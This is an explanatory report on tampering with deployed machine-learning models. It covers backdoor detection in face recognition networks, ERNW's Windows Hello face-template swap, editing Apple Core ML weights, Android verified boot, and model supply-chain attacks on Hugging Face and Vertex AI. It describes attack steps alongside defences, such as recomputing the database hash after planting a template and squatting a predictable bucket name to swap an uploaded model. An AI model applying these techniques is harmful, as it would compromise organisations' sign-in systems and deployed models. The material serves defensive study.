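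The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 networks with one merged pair each and 1,000 with four hidden people each. When they set it to flag one ordinary pair in 1,000 by mistake, it caught 95.6 percent of merged pairs and 92.0 percent of hidden people's pairs. At that setting, an airport that makes 50,000 comparisons a day would get about 50 false alarms a day. When they lowered the rate to one mistake in about 60,000, the detector caught 88.9 percent of merged pairs. It is less reliable when the merged people look alike, because the earlier layer may also fail to tell them apart. It would probably miss Dumford and Scheirer's attack, which changes the first layer and therefore affects every later one.

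Using a second, independently trained network avoids that problem. Unnervik and colleagues translate the vector from one network into the other's format and flag a photograph if the two networks disagree. Their method assumes nothing about the trigger, so it might also detect a hidden person, but they tested it only on backdoors with added patterns. Running two networks takes more computing power.

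### When the change looks legitimate

Schneier called the projection attack "weird" because the attacker already has access inside the system. A reader of his blog replied that an intelligence agency might have that access and want to keep its undercover officers from turning up in police searches.

Zehavi and colleagues describe an easier way to get edited weights into a deployed system. Companies often take a public face recognition network and retrain only its last layer for their own purposes. An attacker can download such a network, edit its last layer and publish the result as an improved version. The attacker's hash or signature would match this file. A company can avoid this by getting the original from its developer, doing the retraining itself and signing the result.

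Comparing a deployed model's hash with the approved file's hash reveals either attack. Dumford and Scheirer worry that if the operator uses an old hash function such as MD5, an attacker could search for altered weights that produce the same hash. But as with MMGuard's check, MD5's known weakness doesn't help an attacker match an existing file's hash.

Khan and colleagues object that a hash shows only that the model has changed, not whom the attacker targeted. An operator who has kept the original file can often identify the target. In the basic version of the hiding attack, subtracting the new last layer from the old one leaves ddᵀW, which contains only the direction d that the attacker flattened. In the toy example, d is (0, 1), and comparing it with the old templates identifies Alice.

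## Windows Hello: replacing the stored face instead of the model

Dumford and Scheirer's search for weights that would let an impostor in took hours of computing and thousands of photographs, and it often failed. It is simpler for an attacker who can write to the stored face templates to replace the victim's template with one of their own face. The network then works as its developer intended and correctly reports a match.

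Baptiste David and Tillmann Oßwald, of the German security company ERNW, replaced the stored face in Windows Hello for Business, which lets employees sign in to company computers with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) funded the work as part of a project analysing Windows security components. They presented it at the TROOPERS conference in June 2025, in the talk *Windows Hello for Business* (David and Oßwald, 2025), and again at Black Hat in Las Vegas that summer. The BSI released the full report in July 2026. It is 170 pages long, according to ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026).

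### From a face to a signature

A company PC with Windows Hello for Business holds a private key for each employee enrolled on it, and the company's sign-in server holds the matching public keys. To sign someone in, the PC sends the server only a digital signature made with that person's private key, never a picture or template of the face. The key is normally in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that makes signatures without exposing the key.

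ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business*, a blog series with the same title as the talk, describes what happens before that signature. The camera captures the face, and the Windows Biometric Service compares it with the stored templates. If one matches, the service returns the account number (security identifier) attached to that template, along with a ticket. Another part of Windows exchanges the ticket for decrypted data that unlocks the key in the TPM. The face match therefore only determines which account number the service returns, and the rest of the sign-in depends on that number.

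A PIN protects the key better than a face does, because Windows uses the PIN in unlocking the key. An attacker who has everything on the PC still has to guess the PIN. A face can't easily be used this way, because two pictures of the same person never give exactly the same numbers, and a key calculated from slightly different numbers would be completely different, just as "hello" and "Hello" have unrelated hashes. Windows uses the face only to decide whether there is a match, and everything it needs to unlock the key afterwards is already on the PC. In cryptographic terms, the face contributes no entropy, meaning no unpredictable input that an attacker would lack.

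Two other researchers, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn, had already exploited this in 2024. According to ERNW, they showed that an administrator could decrypt the data that unlocks the key and sign in as any enrolled user. Their attack didn't involve the templates.

### Inside the template database

Windows keeps the templates in a database file on the PC. ERNW worked out its format by studying the programs that read and write it:

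| Part of the file | Contents | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| First header | The key to the templates, and a SHA-256 hash of the rest of the file | Yes |
| Second header | Version number, and how many records are in use | No |
| One record per user | The account's security identifier and the face template | Only the template |

File permissions keep ordinary users away from the database. If someone changes a record anyway, the file no longer matches the hash in the first header, and replacing that hash requires decrypting the header.

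The weak point is how Windows encrypts the header. It uses a built-in function that doesn't require a key from the calling program. For an ordinary account, the function derives the key from the user's password. But the Windows Biometric Service runs under the system's own account, which has no typed password, and it must read the templates before anyone signs in, so everything needed to derive the key is on the PC. Microsoft's documentation describes the database key as "encrypted to the system", and an administrator can act as the system.

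A toy hash shows what an attacker can do with that access. Suppose Dora has account 1 and template 7, and Emil has account 2 and template 4. The hash multiplies each account number by its template and adds up the results:

1 × 7 + 2 × 4 = 15

If the attacker exchanges the account numbers, the hash changes:

2 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 18

The header still contains 15, so the check would fail. The attacker decrypts the header, replaces 15 with 18 and encrypts it again. Altering data without changing its SHA-256 hash is far harder than altering it without changing this sum, but the attacker doesn't have to do that. They calculate the correct hash of the altered database, as Windows does after a legitimate enrolment.

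### Signing in as somebody else

For its report to Microsoft, ERNW used a PC with two enrolled people, one with an account on the company network and the other a local administrator. The researchers swapped the account numbers in the two records and recomputed the hash, without having to decrypt the templates. Each person's face then opened the other's account. A real victim would probably notice the swap, because their next sign-in would open the wrong account.

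By the time of Black Hat, the researchers no longer needed a second enrolled person. A later ERNW post describes how an attacker can enrol their own face on any computer, extract the template and insert it into the target PC's database under the victim's account. Neowin's *Here's how hackers can trick Windows Hello into thinking it's you* describes the live demonstration. David signed in with his face, then Oßwald, acting as a local administrator, ran a few lines of code. Seconds later, the PC unlocked for Oßwald as if he were David. If the planted template replaces the victim's, the victim's face stops working, but many people would assume the camera was at fault and type their PIN.

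Microsoft says that the biometric data is specific to the device and never leaves it. This is how Windows normally handles templates, but it doesn't stop a PC from accepting a template from elsewhere, as happened with Oßwald's.

An administrator can also decrypt the templates and keep them. Restoring the database from a backup removes a planted template, but it can't undo a theft, and people can't change their faces the way they change passwords.

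Both demonstrations start from administrator rights, so the objection that such an attacker already controls the machine applies here too. It is weaker in a company, because the server accepts signatures from the PC. A helpdesk employee may administer the finance director's laptop without having any rights on the finance server. They could sign in to that server as the director by replacing the face stored on the laptop with their own.

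The attacker has to sit in front of the camera, however, which suits a colleague better than a remote intruder. A remote intruder could instead use Mollema and Coburn's attack, or use the victim's key from a session the victim has already opened, a technique Mollema covers in *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence*.

The server would receive a valid signature from the usual PC, so its records would contain little evidence of the tampering. The PC is a better place to look, because ERNW's tool called Windows' own decryption function, and the researchers say this typically gives defenders plenty of chances to detect it.

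### A check the attacker can renew

ERNW didn't touch the recognition model, so comparing the model file with the developer's hash would find nothing wrong here.

The hash in the database header would reveal an edit by someone who could write to the database but not decrypt the header. Encrypting the hash added a step for the attacker, but the check still failed because the key was on the same machine. The attacker could edit the records, decrypt the header and update the hash to match. Husky AI's start-up check had a similar weakness.

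A signature from Microsoft wouldn't solve this. A developer can sign a model once, at release, but face templates are created when people enrol on the PC, and every enrolment changes the database. The PC therefore has to renew the check itself, which requires a secret that the enrolment program can use but the administrator can't.

### Why a TPM would not be enough

People asked ERNW why Microsoft doesn't use the TPM to protect the templates. ERNW considered two ways of doing so and found no significant benefit in either.

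The TPM has little memory for storing the templates, and the amount depends on the manufacturer. Storing them there also would not stop an attacker with the same rights as Windows from reading them, because Windows itself would have to read them without supplying a secret.

Alternatively, Windows could leave the templates on the disk and encrypt them with a key that the TPM protects. This solves the memory problem, but decryption still requires no secret from outside the PC, so an attacker could have the TPM decrypt the templates just as the biometric service does, without extracting the key. The TPM would help against a thief who took only the disk, since the chip would stay in the PC.

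ERNW concludes that the only solution is to make the face part of the key, a design researchers call a biometric cryptosystem. In a toy version, a face gives a single measurement and every key is a multiple of 10. Dora's face measures 43 when she enrols, and her key is 70. The PC stores only the difference, 27. The next day her face measures 45, so the PC adds 27 to get 72 and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 10, which is her key, 70. Emil's face measures 12, so the PC gets 39 and rounds it to 40, which is the wrong key. Emil could replace the 27 with a number that suits his own face, but he would need to know Dora's key to choose that number.

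A real system would use many measurements, but a face would still be a fairly weak secret. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like Dora to pass. An attacker who had copied the stored difference could run faces through the calculation and expect a match after about 100,000 attempts. ERNW also points out that Microsoft would have to overhaul the system's architecture.

### Enhanced Sign-in Security

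ERNW reported the attack to Microsoft but expected no fix, because Microsoft had left similar problems unresolved and already offered an optional mode that prevents this attack, Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS). ESS moves the matching and the keys to a place that the administrator can't reach. ERNW's argument about the TPM doesn't rule out this defense, even though ESS doesn't derive a secret from the face either.

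Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* explains the design. A hypervisor, a program that runs underneath Windows, sets aside part of the computer's memory as a trusted execution environment. The camera sends its pictures straight to this memory, where the face recognition program runs out of reach of the rest of Windows. The program creates the templates, encrypts them with keys that exist only in the isolated memory, and saves them to the ordinary disk. After a match, the isolated software authorises the TPM, over a secure channel, to use the employee's key. It sets up this channel with information that the TPM shares while the computer starts.

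An administrator can still delete or damage the database, which would force people to use their PINs. To plant a face, an administrator would need the keys in the isolated area, which they can't get from ordinary Windows. The protection depends on the hypervisor, so a flaw there could give an administrator access again.

Fingerprint readers for ESS match fingerprints and store the templates on their own chip. Each has a factory-installed certificate that lets Windows check that the reader is genuine.

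Microsoft has also dealt with other flaws in Windows Hello in 2026. STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2026) describes a January flaw that let a local attacker with no privileges tamper with Windows Hello. Microsoft's August advisory, *Windows Hello Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), concerns another. Fixing a flaw like the one from January keeps out ordinary users but not administrators, who can already reach the template database.

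### Which PCs support it

For face recognition, ESS needs a TPM 2.0, one of a limited range of infrared cameras and chipsets, and compatible drivers. The manufacturer also has to list the protected camera in the PC's firmware. A company therefore can't add ESS to an unsuitable laptop with a software update.

Microsoft supported ESS only on PCs that the manufacturer had configured for it, according to an older version of its documentation. Users with suitable hardware can now turn it on themselves. It is on by default on all Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers built for AI features, though some of these PCs have no suitable built-in sensor.

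The August 2026 update added support for external fingerprint readers but not for external cameras, according to Windows Central's *Not sure whether to use Windows Hello or Enhanced Sign‑in Security?* (2026). This excludes face sign-in on a desktop PC with a separate webcam. Microsoft hasn't given a reason, but ERNW describes a 2021 attack in which a USB device posed as a camera and sent Windows Hello fake infrared pictures.

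Many business PCs still lack the hardware that ESS requires. The BSI notes that very few sensors fully support ESS, according to *Windows Hello Under the Microscope* (2026), the IT company Fame Systems' summary of the report. The technology blog BornCity reported Oßwald as saying that ERNW's own AMD-based ThinkPads have no secure camera sensor.

Users can also turn ESS off, for example to sign in with an external camera. On a shared PC, the lowest level of protection applies to everyone. When an administrator upgrades such a PC to ESS, all its users have to enrol again, and Windows deletes the old enrolments. This is inconvenient but sensible, since an attacker could have planted one of the old templates. Windows logs whether each sensor runs in isolation, so a company can collect these entries to find PCs where ESS is off.

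### PCs without it

ap Verlag's *Projekt »Windows seziert«*, a reprint of the BSI's announcement, lists the agency's recommendations. Apart from turning on ESS, the BSI advises companies to enrol only one person per device, encrypt the disk and use a TPM that limits PIN guesses.

Enrolling only one person prevents the identity swap, because there is no second record to exchange, but an attacker can still plant a template in the only record. Disk encryption stops someone from removing the drive and editing the database on another computer, but it doesn't stop an administrator from editing it while the PC is running. Where ESS isn't available, limiting who has administrator rights is therefore the most important protection.

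According to Fame Systems, the BSI considers a long PIN, combined with the TPM's limit on guesses, safer in some respects than face sign-in without ESS. A company relying on the PIN would also have to turn off face sign-in. David and Oßwald explain that each sign-in method unlocks its own encrypted copy of the same key, so an attacker could ignore the PIN and use the face.

The PIN also has to be long. WinFuture's *TU Berlin* (2026) reports that in November 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin bypassed the TPM's limit on wrong guesses by inserting an extra chip. TU Berlin's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026) recommends longer PINs. Assuming one guess per second, an attacker could try every four-digit PIN in under three hours and every six-digit PIN in about 12 days, but would need about three years for eight digits. The attack requires physical access to the PC, so it is mainly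 a risk for lost and stolen computers.

Microsoft also announced in *Expand passwordless access with confidence* (2026), published the same month, that users will sign in with their PIN first after a restart and can use their face only for later unlocks. Someone who had planted a face would have to wait until the victim had typed the PIN and locked the screen. In principle, Windows could also use that PIN to encrypt the template database, which would supply the missing secret. An administrator might still find the key in memory afterwards, so the keys would also need to be isolated.

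New event logs will record whether someone unlocked the PC with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. An unlock with a planted face would look the same as a genuine one in these logs, but it would stand out if it happened while the employee was on holiday.

### Poor enrolments

Even an isolated database can contain a bad template if the enrolment went wrong. Biometric Update's *BSI analysis exposes limits of Windows Hello biometrics* describes tests from the BSI report on a 2021 edition of Windows 10. The researchers enrolled a mask in place of a real face and then signed in with a different mask of the same person.

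In another test, one person enrolled wearing a scarf, glasses and a hood, and a second person wearing the same things could sign in. The researchers couldn't repeat this when the first person enrolled with an uncovered face. Microsoft has since improved its face recognition, so current versions may behave differently. A company can avoid the problem by having someone check each employee's identity and watch them enrol with their face uncovered.

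## Apple's built-in models: a sixteen-byte edit behind a sealed system volume

Windows must be able to rewrite its face database because people can enrol at any time. A model that comes with an operating system doesn't change between updates, so its maker can lock it more firmly. Apple keeps many of its models on the sealed system volume. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) got past that protection on a virtual iPhone and changed 16 bytes of a model, which flipped seven of the eight answers they checked.

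### What the researchers collected

The researchers mostly studied other weaknesses, but they also examined Core ML, the software that runs models on Apple devices. They gathered 1,137 model artifacts (model files, model folders and loose files of weights) from systems for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs. The models sort text messages, predict when a battery will finish charging, rank suggestions and analyse photos. The count includes each platform's copy of a model, so there are fewer than 1,137 different models. In one format, for example, all 22 iPad models matched iPhone models byte for byte.

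The researchers' program could read the weights directly in 368 of the artifacts, about a third. Apple may not have protected the rest. The program found no encryption in any format it recognised, and some of the other models store rounded weights that are just as easy to interpret. The count may be slightly too high, because the program accepted a weight file if a sample of it looked like ordinary decimal numbers, and 43 of the 281 files that passed did so only on samples in which every number was the same.

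App developers can encrypt their own models with Apple's tools, according to Apple's *Core ML* page. Readable weights mainly help an attacker who wants to fool a model. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied the model from an Android service that blurs nudity in messages and used it to make harmless pictures that the service blurred, without altering any file on the phone. For tampering, write access to the files matters more than whether the weights are readable.

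### Three ways onto a device

Some of Apple's models are part of the operating system, so they are stored on the system volume and change only when the system does. Others come as separately packaged assets, which let Apple try out different versions without a system update. The device downloads a third group when it needs them. The system volume's seal covers only the first group. On a Mac, the downloaded models appear under "/System/Library" but are actually stored on the writable data volume.

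A download can have its own seal, however. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025), a Mac blog article, reports that the models behind Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, come in sealed disk images. Each image is a file that contains a small file system. When the Mac starts, macOS checks each image's signature and hash before making the contents available. macOS 15.5 loaded 23 of these images, totaling 7.2 gigabytes. Version 26.2 loads 28, including one for generating pictures, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026).

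Agyemang and colleagues assumed that everything Apple delivers is genuine, and didn't study the interception of downloads. They also didn't test whether a device would load a downloaded model that someone had edited in storage. Both models they successfully altered came with the operating system.

### How the seal works

Apple signs a single hash that depends on every file on the system volume, instead of signing each file separately. The device hashes each piece of data, then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until only one hash is left. Apple calls this root hash the seal.

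In a toy version, the volume has four pieces of data, whose hashes are 3, 8, 5 and 1. To combine two hashes, the device doubles the first and adds the second:

2 × 3 + 8 = 14

2 × 5 + 1 = 11

2 × 14 + 11 = 39

Apple signs the 39. Suppose an attacker edits a model in the third piece, changing that piece's hash from 5 to 6. The second line now gives 13 and the third line gives 41, which doesn't match the signed 39. The attacker could also store the new hashes, but can't produce Apple's signature for 41.

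To check the third piece, the device needs only the hash of the fourth, 1, and the combined hash of the first two, 14, so it doesn't have to read those three pieces. A phone can therefore check a small model without hashing gigabytes of unrelated files.

Apple's *Signed system volume security* describes three checks. During an update, the device computes the seal from the files it has just installed and compares it with the value Apple signed. The device checks the seal again at every start, and on iPhones, iPads and recent Macs it does so before the main part of the operating system takes over. If the seal doesn't match, the device won't start normally and prompts the user to reinstall or update the system. Whenever a program reads data from the volume, the file system hashes that data and withholds it if the result differs from the stored hash.

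Because of this last check, Core ML doesn't need to check a model file again when loading it. Agyemang and colleagues write that Apple's software doesn't re-verify individual data files when it uses them, and they found no such check in Core ML, but the file system beneath Core ML checks the same bytes as it reads them. This also prevents an attacker from swapping the file between the check and the read, which is possible with the simplest kind of start-up check on the husky server.

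Users can't turn off the seal on iPhones and iPads. On a Mac, they must first choose a lower security mode and turn off FileVault, Apple's disk encryption.

### Sixteen bytes

The altered model selects whether to group a user's recent interactions together ("clustering") or show the latest ones ("recency"). Its weight file is 208 bytes, enough for at most 52 four-byte numbers. The researchers replaced four of these numbers with extreme values. For seven of eight test inputs, the output changed from clustering to recency with a reported probability of 1.0. The eighth became a 50/50 tie.

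A small example shows how four numbers can do this. Suppose the last step calculates two scores from two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are never negative:

clustering = 2h₁ + h₂

recency = h₁ + h₂

If both numbers are 1, the scores are 3 and 2, and softmax gives clustering 73 percent. An attacker replaces the four weights:

clustering = −1000h₁ − 1000h₂

recency = 1000h₁ + 1000h₂

The scores are now −2,000 and 2,000, so recency gets practically 100 percent. It would win for any input unless h₁ and h₂ were both 0, which would make the scores equal. Something similar may explain the tie.

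In a second test, the researchers reversed the signs of 64 bytes of weights in a model that predicts whether someone will use a widget. The model's prediction changed from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged" for every test input.

Neither model processes images. The researchers also called both models from their own test program, which loaded the exact files the system uses, but they never saw a system service act on a changed output. The test shows that the altered weights load and run, but not whether a user would have noticed anything.

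The choice of device matters even more, because the virtual iPhone was jailbroken, meaning the researchers had removed Apple's restrictions on what software could do. They created it with Lakr233's free tool *vphone-cli*, which modifies the phone's startup software in every version it offers. On this device, a single command made the system volume writable until the next restart. The edited files then loaded without an error, so the check on reading was evidently not protecting them. On a stock iPhone with the seal in force, the file system should block reads of the edited weights.

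### Who could make the edit

The study separates attackers by the access they have:

| Attacker | Models on the sealed volume | Models stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary app | Can load some, can't change any | Can change its own |
| An administrator on a stock device | Can read all, can't change any | Can write to the storage, but the study has no test of an edited model there |
| Someone who controls the boot process | Can change all | Can change all |

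Apps run in a sandbox, which limits the files and services they can reach. Agyemang and colleagues ran their tests outside it, so the first row is partly based on what Apple's public programming interface allows.

The second row shows the biggest difference between Apple's design and the cases on PCs and servers. On the husky server, and on a Windows PC without Enhanced Sign-in Security, an administrator could change anything the recognition system relied on. An iPhone's owner has no administrator account, so an attacker would first need to exploit a security flaw to gain those rights, and even then could not rewrite the built-in models.

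Only the third attacker matches the conditions of the test. The 16 bytes are easy to change, but an attacker first has to break the phone's startup process, and the study doesn't measure how hard that is on a real phone. Its abstract describes the obstacle as one mount command on a jailbroken device, which is accurate but assumes the hard part, jailbreaking the device, is already done.

### What survives a restart

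The researchers report that restarting the device resealed the volume and brought back the original predictions. They conclude that an edit can't last if the attacker gains administrator rights only while the phone is running. But they also write that they had restored the original files and verified their hashes both before and after the restart. If the original files were already back in place, the original predictions would have returned anyway, and the restart didn't test whether an edit survives. The conclusion is still very likely right for a stock device, because Apple's documentation describes a check at every start.

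Elsewhere they argue that someone who controls the boot process can make an altered model persist "with the seal intact". Taken literally, this can't be correct, because changing any byte changes the root hash, which then no longer matches the one Apple signed. Such an attacker could instead alter the software that compares the hashes, so that the phone starts despite the mismatch.

That software is also protected. amarioguy (2025) explains in *An analysis of iBoot’s Image4 parser* that Apple signs one list of hashes for the components involved in starting the device. Since iOS 15, the list has included the system volume's root hash. To make an edit last, an attacker therefore has to defeat an earlier step in the same chain, and do so again at each restart unless that break also lasts. Agyemang and colleagues describe persistence as possible but report no experiment in which an altered model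 remained in place after a restart.

### Verified boot on Android

Android protects its system files in much the same way. The Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity* explains that Android divides the system partition into blocks, typically of 4 kilobytes, and computes a 32-byte hash for each. A 4-kilobyte block holds 128 of these hashes, so three levels of hashes are enough for an 8-gigabyte partition. To check any one block, the phone has to hash that block and three blocks of hashes, 16 kilobytes in all.

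Like Apple's file system, Android checks each block when a program reads it, because hashing a whole partition at every start would take a long time and drain the battery. The root hash must also be signed. The key for checking that signature depends on earlier steps, beginning with a key burned into the device, and each step verifies the next before starting it.

According to the documentation, the check runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker who takes control before the kernel starts keeps that control. The documentation also says a security app can't replace the check, because malicious software with administrator rights often has more power than the program looking for it and can give that program false information. An app that hashed the models on a phone with such software might receive the original bytes while the recognition system used different ones,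 as in one version of the subnet replacement attack.

When a block fails the check, an Android phone set up as Google recommends restarts and warns the user that its data is corrupt. Programs that then try to read the block get an error. Since version 7.0, Android can also store extra data for repairing damaged blocks, so the phone might undo a 16-byte edit by reconstructing the original block.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a system is up to date. An attacker could install an older version of Android with a known flaw, use the flaw to break in, and make the break-in permanent. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes the usual protection, in which the phone uses tamper-evident storage to record the newest version it has run and won't start an older one. Models have the same problem, since an old model with a known weakness still has its maker's genuine signature.

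Verified boot covers the version of Android the phone starts, including its data files, but not everything that is added later. Guyomard and colleagues found SafetyCore's model among files the service had downloaded. Such models depend on other protection, such as the signature on an app's package.

### The models that look at pictures

On the virtual iPhone, the researchers counted 15 models for recognising text, six for understanding scenes and four for analysing photos and videos. Core ML loads these vision models too, and they found no separate check on model data in the code they inspected. An attacker who could write to the sealed volume could therefore probably edit a vision model and have it load.

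The effect of a similar edit on a vision network is harder to predict, because the network may have millions of weights, while the interaction model is so small that four numbers were a substantial part of it. A tiny edit can still work, as the raised bias in Husky AI showed, but it affects every picture. To change the answer only for chosen pictures or people, an attacker would need one of the more elaborate methods, which the study did not test on Apple's models.

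Identical files would save the attacker some work, because an edit designed for the model file on an iPhone would also fit an identical copy on an iPad. The attacker would still have to break into each device. Defenders benefit too, because Apple publishes its system software, so anyone can extract the original model and compute the correct hash.

The finding doesn't apply to unlocking a phone with Face ID. Apple's *Facial matching security* explains that Face ID uses its own neural networks inside the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that the main operating system can't inspect. Editing a Core ML file on the system volume doesn't change those networks.

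An unmodified vision model in the collection, which recognises hand gestures, crashed every program that the researchers used to load it. They traced the fault to a routine that read past the end of the weight file. A hash or signature would not have helped, because the file was exactly the one Apple had released. They propose comparing the model's description with the actual length of its weight file before using the model.

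### Models designed to change

Some models are supposed to change on the device. In the collection, 11 artifacts had a setting that allows this. They are copies of just three models: the two that the researchers altered and one that predicts streaming bandwidth.

Apple's 2019 talk *Core ML 3 Framework* includes a vision example. A teacher marking homework on a tablet wants the app to add a sticker whenever she draws a certain sketch, so she gives it a few examples of each sketch. A fixed neural network turns every drawing into numbers, and a second component looks for the most similar stored example. Learning a new sketch changes only the stored examples.

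Suppose the network turns a drawing of a star into (2, 9), which means a smiling face, and a drawing of a figure 5 into (8, 1), which means a high five. If a new drawing produces (3, 8), it is much closer to the star, so the app adds the smiling face. Someone who can edit the app's stored data could swap the two meanings without changing the network, much as ERNW swapped the account numbers in the Windows face database.

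Updating a model in this way leaves the original unchanged, so the original can stay sealed. Core ML produces a new version in memory, and the app has to save it somewhere writable. This personal version won't match the developer's hash, because each user's version is different.

Agyemang and colleagues argue that personalisation looks the same as tampering at the file level, and they recommend signing to protect updatable models. In the homework app, the developer can sign the fixed network, which leaves only the examples unprotected. The device would have to sign those itself after every lesson, with a key that other programs can't use. But an attacker who had taken over the app could get the device to sign false examples too. The user can fix this by deleting the personal version and starting again from the original.

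The researchers also put meaningless data in the folder that describes how to update a model. The predictions stayed the same because Core ML doesn't read that folder when it runs the model, so an attacker has to edit the weights to change them.

### Would a check at load time help?

Agyemang and colleagues want Core ML to hash each built-in model when it loads and compare the result with a trusted value. This check would have caught both of their successful edits. The text-message models they timed took up to 384 milliseconds to load for the first time, and hashing a file of a megabyte or two should add only a few more.

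The attacker in the test could remove the check, because somebody who controls the boot process can replace the kernel, and with it whatever prevents changes to Core ML. The check would have caught the researchers because they edited only the weights. On a stock device, the file system already rejects an edited model. For models on the sealed volume, a second check would mostly stop attackers who had broken the first one and hadn't expected another.

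The researchers seem partly to share this view. They didn't report the missing check to Apple, because exploiting it requires administrator rights on the device, but they did report the crash and two leaks of internal names. Apple confirmed the crash but declined all three reports, saying the issues didn't cross a security boundary. Those replies don't concern the weights, though Apple could easily give the same answer about them.

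Companies draw this boundary in different places. Microsoft writes that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition". Researchers at the security company SafeBreach call Microsoft's boundary too narrow, according to SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*. They showed that an administrator could restore old, vulnerable parts of the Windows kernel and use them to disable security controls. Their objection applies less to Apple's design, because the seal is meant to stop administrators too. The design does not cover an attacker who controls what runs before the seal is checked.

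The proposal makes more sense for models stored outside the system volume. An administrator on a stock iPhone can write to some of that storage, but a check in Core ML would still be on the sealed volume, where the attacker couldn't change it. Macs already do something similar for Apple Intelligence with sealed disk images. For other downloaded models, Core ML could check a signature, as Android apps can.

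A check would also help on a Mac whose owner has turned off the system volume's seal. Apple's code signing still applies there, but it covers programs when they run and not the data they read. An intruder might then be able to edit a model while the signature on Core ML still prevented changes to the program that loads it. A hash check inside that program would detect the edit, as long as the program's signature also covered the expected hash.

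## Cloud platforms and model repositories: changing the model before it is loaded

A model on a cloud platform usually passes through several storage systems with different owners before a server loads it, whereas Apple delivers an iPhone's built-in models with the operating system, under a single signature. An attacker who can write to one of those storage systems can change the model without logging in to the server.

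### From repository to endpoint

Suppose the company behind the hard-hat camera moves its image recognition to the cloud, and 300 building sites send their pictures to one web address. An engineer downloads a network from the public repository Hugging Face, trains it on hard hats and uploads the result to a storage bucket. The company's registry lists the new version and the location of its files. A serving program on each of 40 servers loads the model and runs it on incoming pictures. The endpoint consists of the web address and the setting that determines which version of the model is used.

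| Stage | What an attacker could change | Who can normally write there |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository | The published network | The publisher, and anyone who has the publisher's access token |
| Storage bucket | The company's own model file | Every account with write permission for the bucket |
| Registry | Which file counts as the current version | People and programs that may register versions |
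| Serving program | The copy in memory | The server's administrator |
| Endpoint | Which version answers requests | People and programs that may deploy models |

An attacker needed an account on the web server to overwrite the husky model. A cloud storage service checks only whether a request carries a valid credential, such as a key or token, and whether its account may write to the bucket. Someone who steals the upload program's key from an engineer's laptop can therefore replace the hard-hat model from anywhere, without any rights on the 40 servers.

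An attacker can do the same damage without a stolen key if a program's permissions are too broad. A program that saves photographs from the gates needs to write to only one bucket. If an engineer saves time by giving it write permission for all the company's buckets, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the program can also replace the model.

As on the husky server, the altered file has no effect until a server restarts. But cloud platforms start and stop servers as demand changes, and each new server fetches the current file. If ten of the 40 servers have restarted since the change, a picture has a one in four chance of reaching an altered model. A bare-headed worker with a green sticker would then get in on some attempts but not others.

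This mixture also makes regular tests on fixed images less reliable. If the endpoint picks servers at random, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of five test pictures reaches an altered server, and the test detects the change only if a picture that reaches one also reveals it. The company should test each server separately.

### A deleted publisher's name

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that anyone could re-register the name of a publisher that had deleted its account. Both work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

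In one fictional example, a company called DentalAI publishes a model, toothfAIry, that finds cavities in dental images. Clinics' software fetches the model as "DentalAI/toothfAIry". If DentalAI deletes its account, an attacker can register as DentalAI and upload a different model called toothfAIry. The next clinic to install the software then gets the attacker's model.

If DentalAI simply deletes its account, downloads fail until somebody takes over the name, which gives the clinics some warning. They get no such warning if another company buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and then deletes DentalAI's. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the clinics' software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

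Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two platforms that let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue. Both catalogues still offered models whose publishers no longer existed. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with hidden code that opened a remote connection to them. When they deployed the models from the catalogues, the code ran. On Vertex AI, it gave them access to a container with limited reach. On Azure, they got the endpoint's permissions, which an attacker could use as a first step into the customer's cloud environment.

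The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names an attacker could register. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several vulnerable models.

The tests showed that an outsider could choose which file a platform loaded. They didn't include a vision model altered to give different answers, but substituting one would require no further access. A scanner that checks only for malicious code would also miss a backdoor in the weights of a working cavity detector.

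Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and blocks their deployment. An attacker who registers a publisher's name within hours of it becoming available might still avoid detection, because a publisher with that name would exist again by the next scan. Saraf and Balassiano describe no similar change by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and warn that the risk remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

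### A bucket with a predictable name

An attacker can also replace a model while its owner is uploading it. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes how this worked on Vertex AI in early 2026. The attacker could do it without access to the victim's account, using only their own Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often easy to find.

Google's software library for Vertex AI copies a model to a temporary bucket before registering it. If the developer hadn't chosen a bucket, the library built a name from the project ID and the region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who predicted the name could create the bucket first. The library checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket.

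The attacker then had to replace the file before Vertex AI read it. In Unit 42's test, a program detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the model after 1.4 seconds. Vertex AI read the replacement about one second later. Code hidden in the replacement ran when the model loaded and sent the researchers a credential from the server. With it, they could read the files of other models deployed in the same Google-managed project, including all the trained weights of one model. Unit 42 doesn't report changing any of those models.

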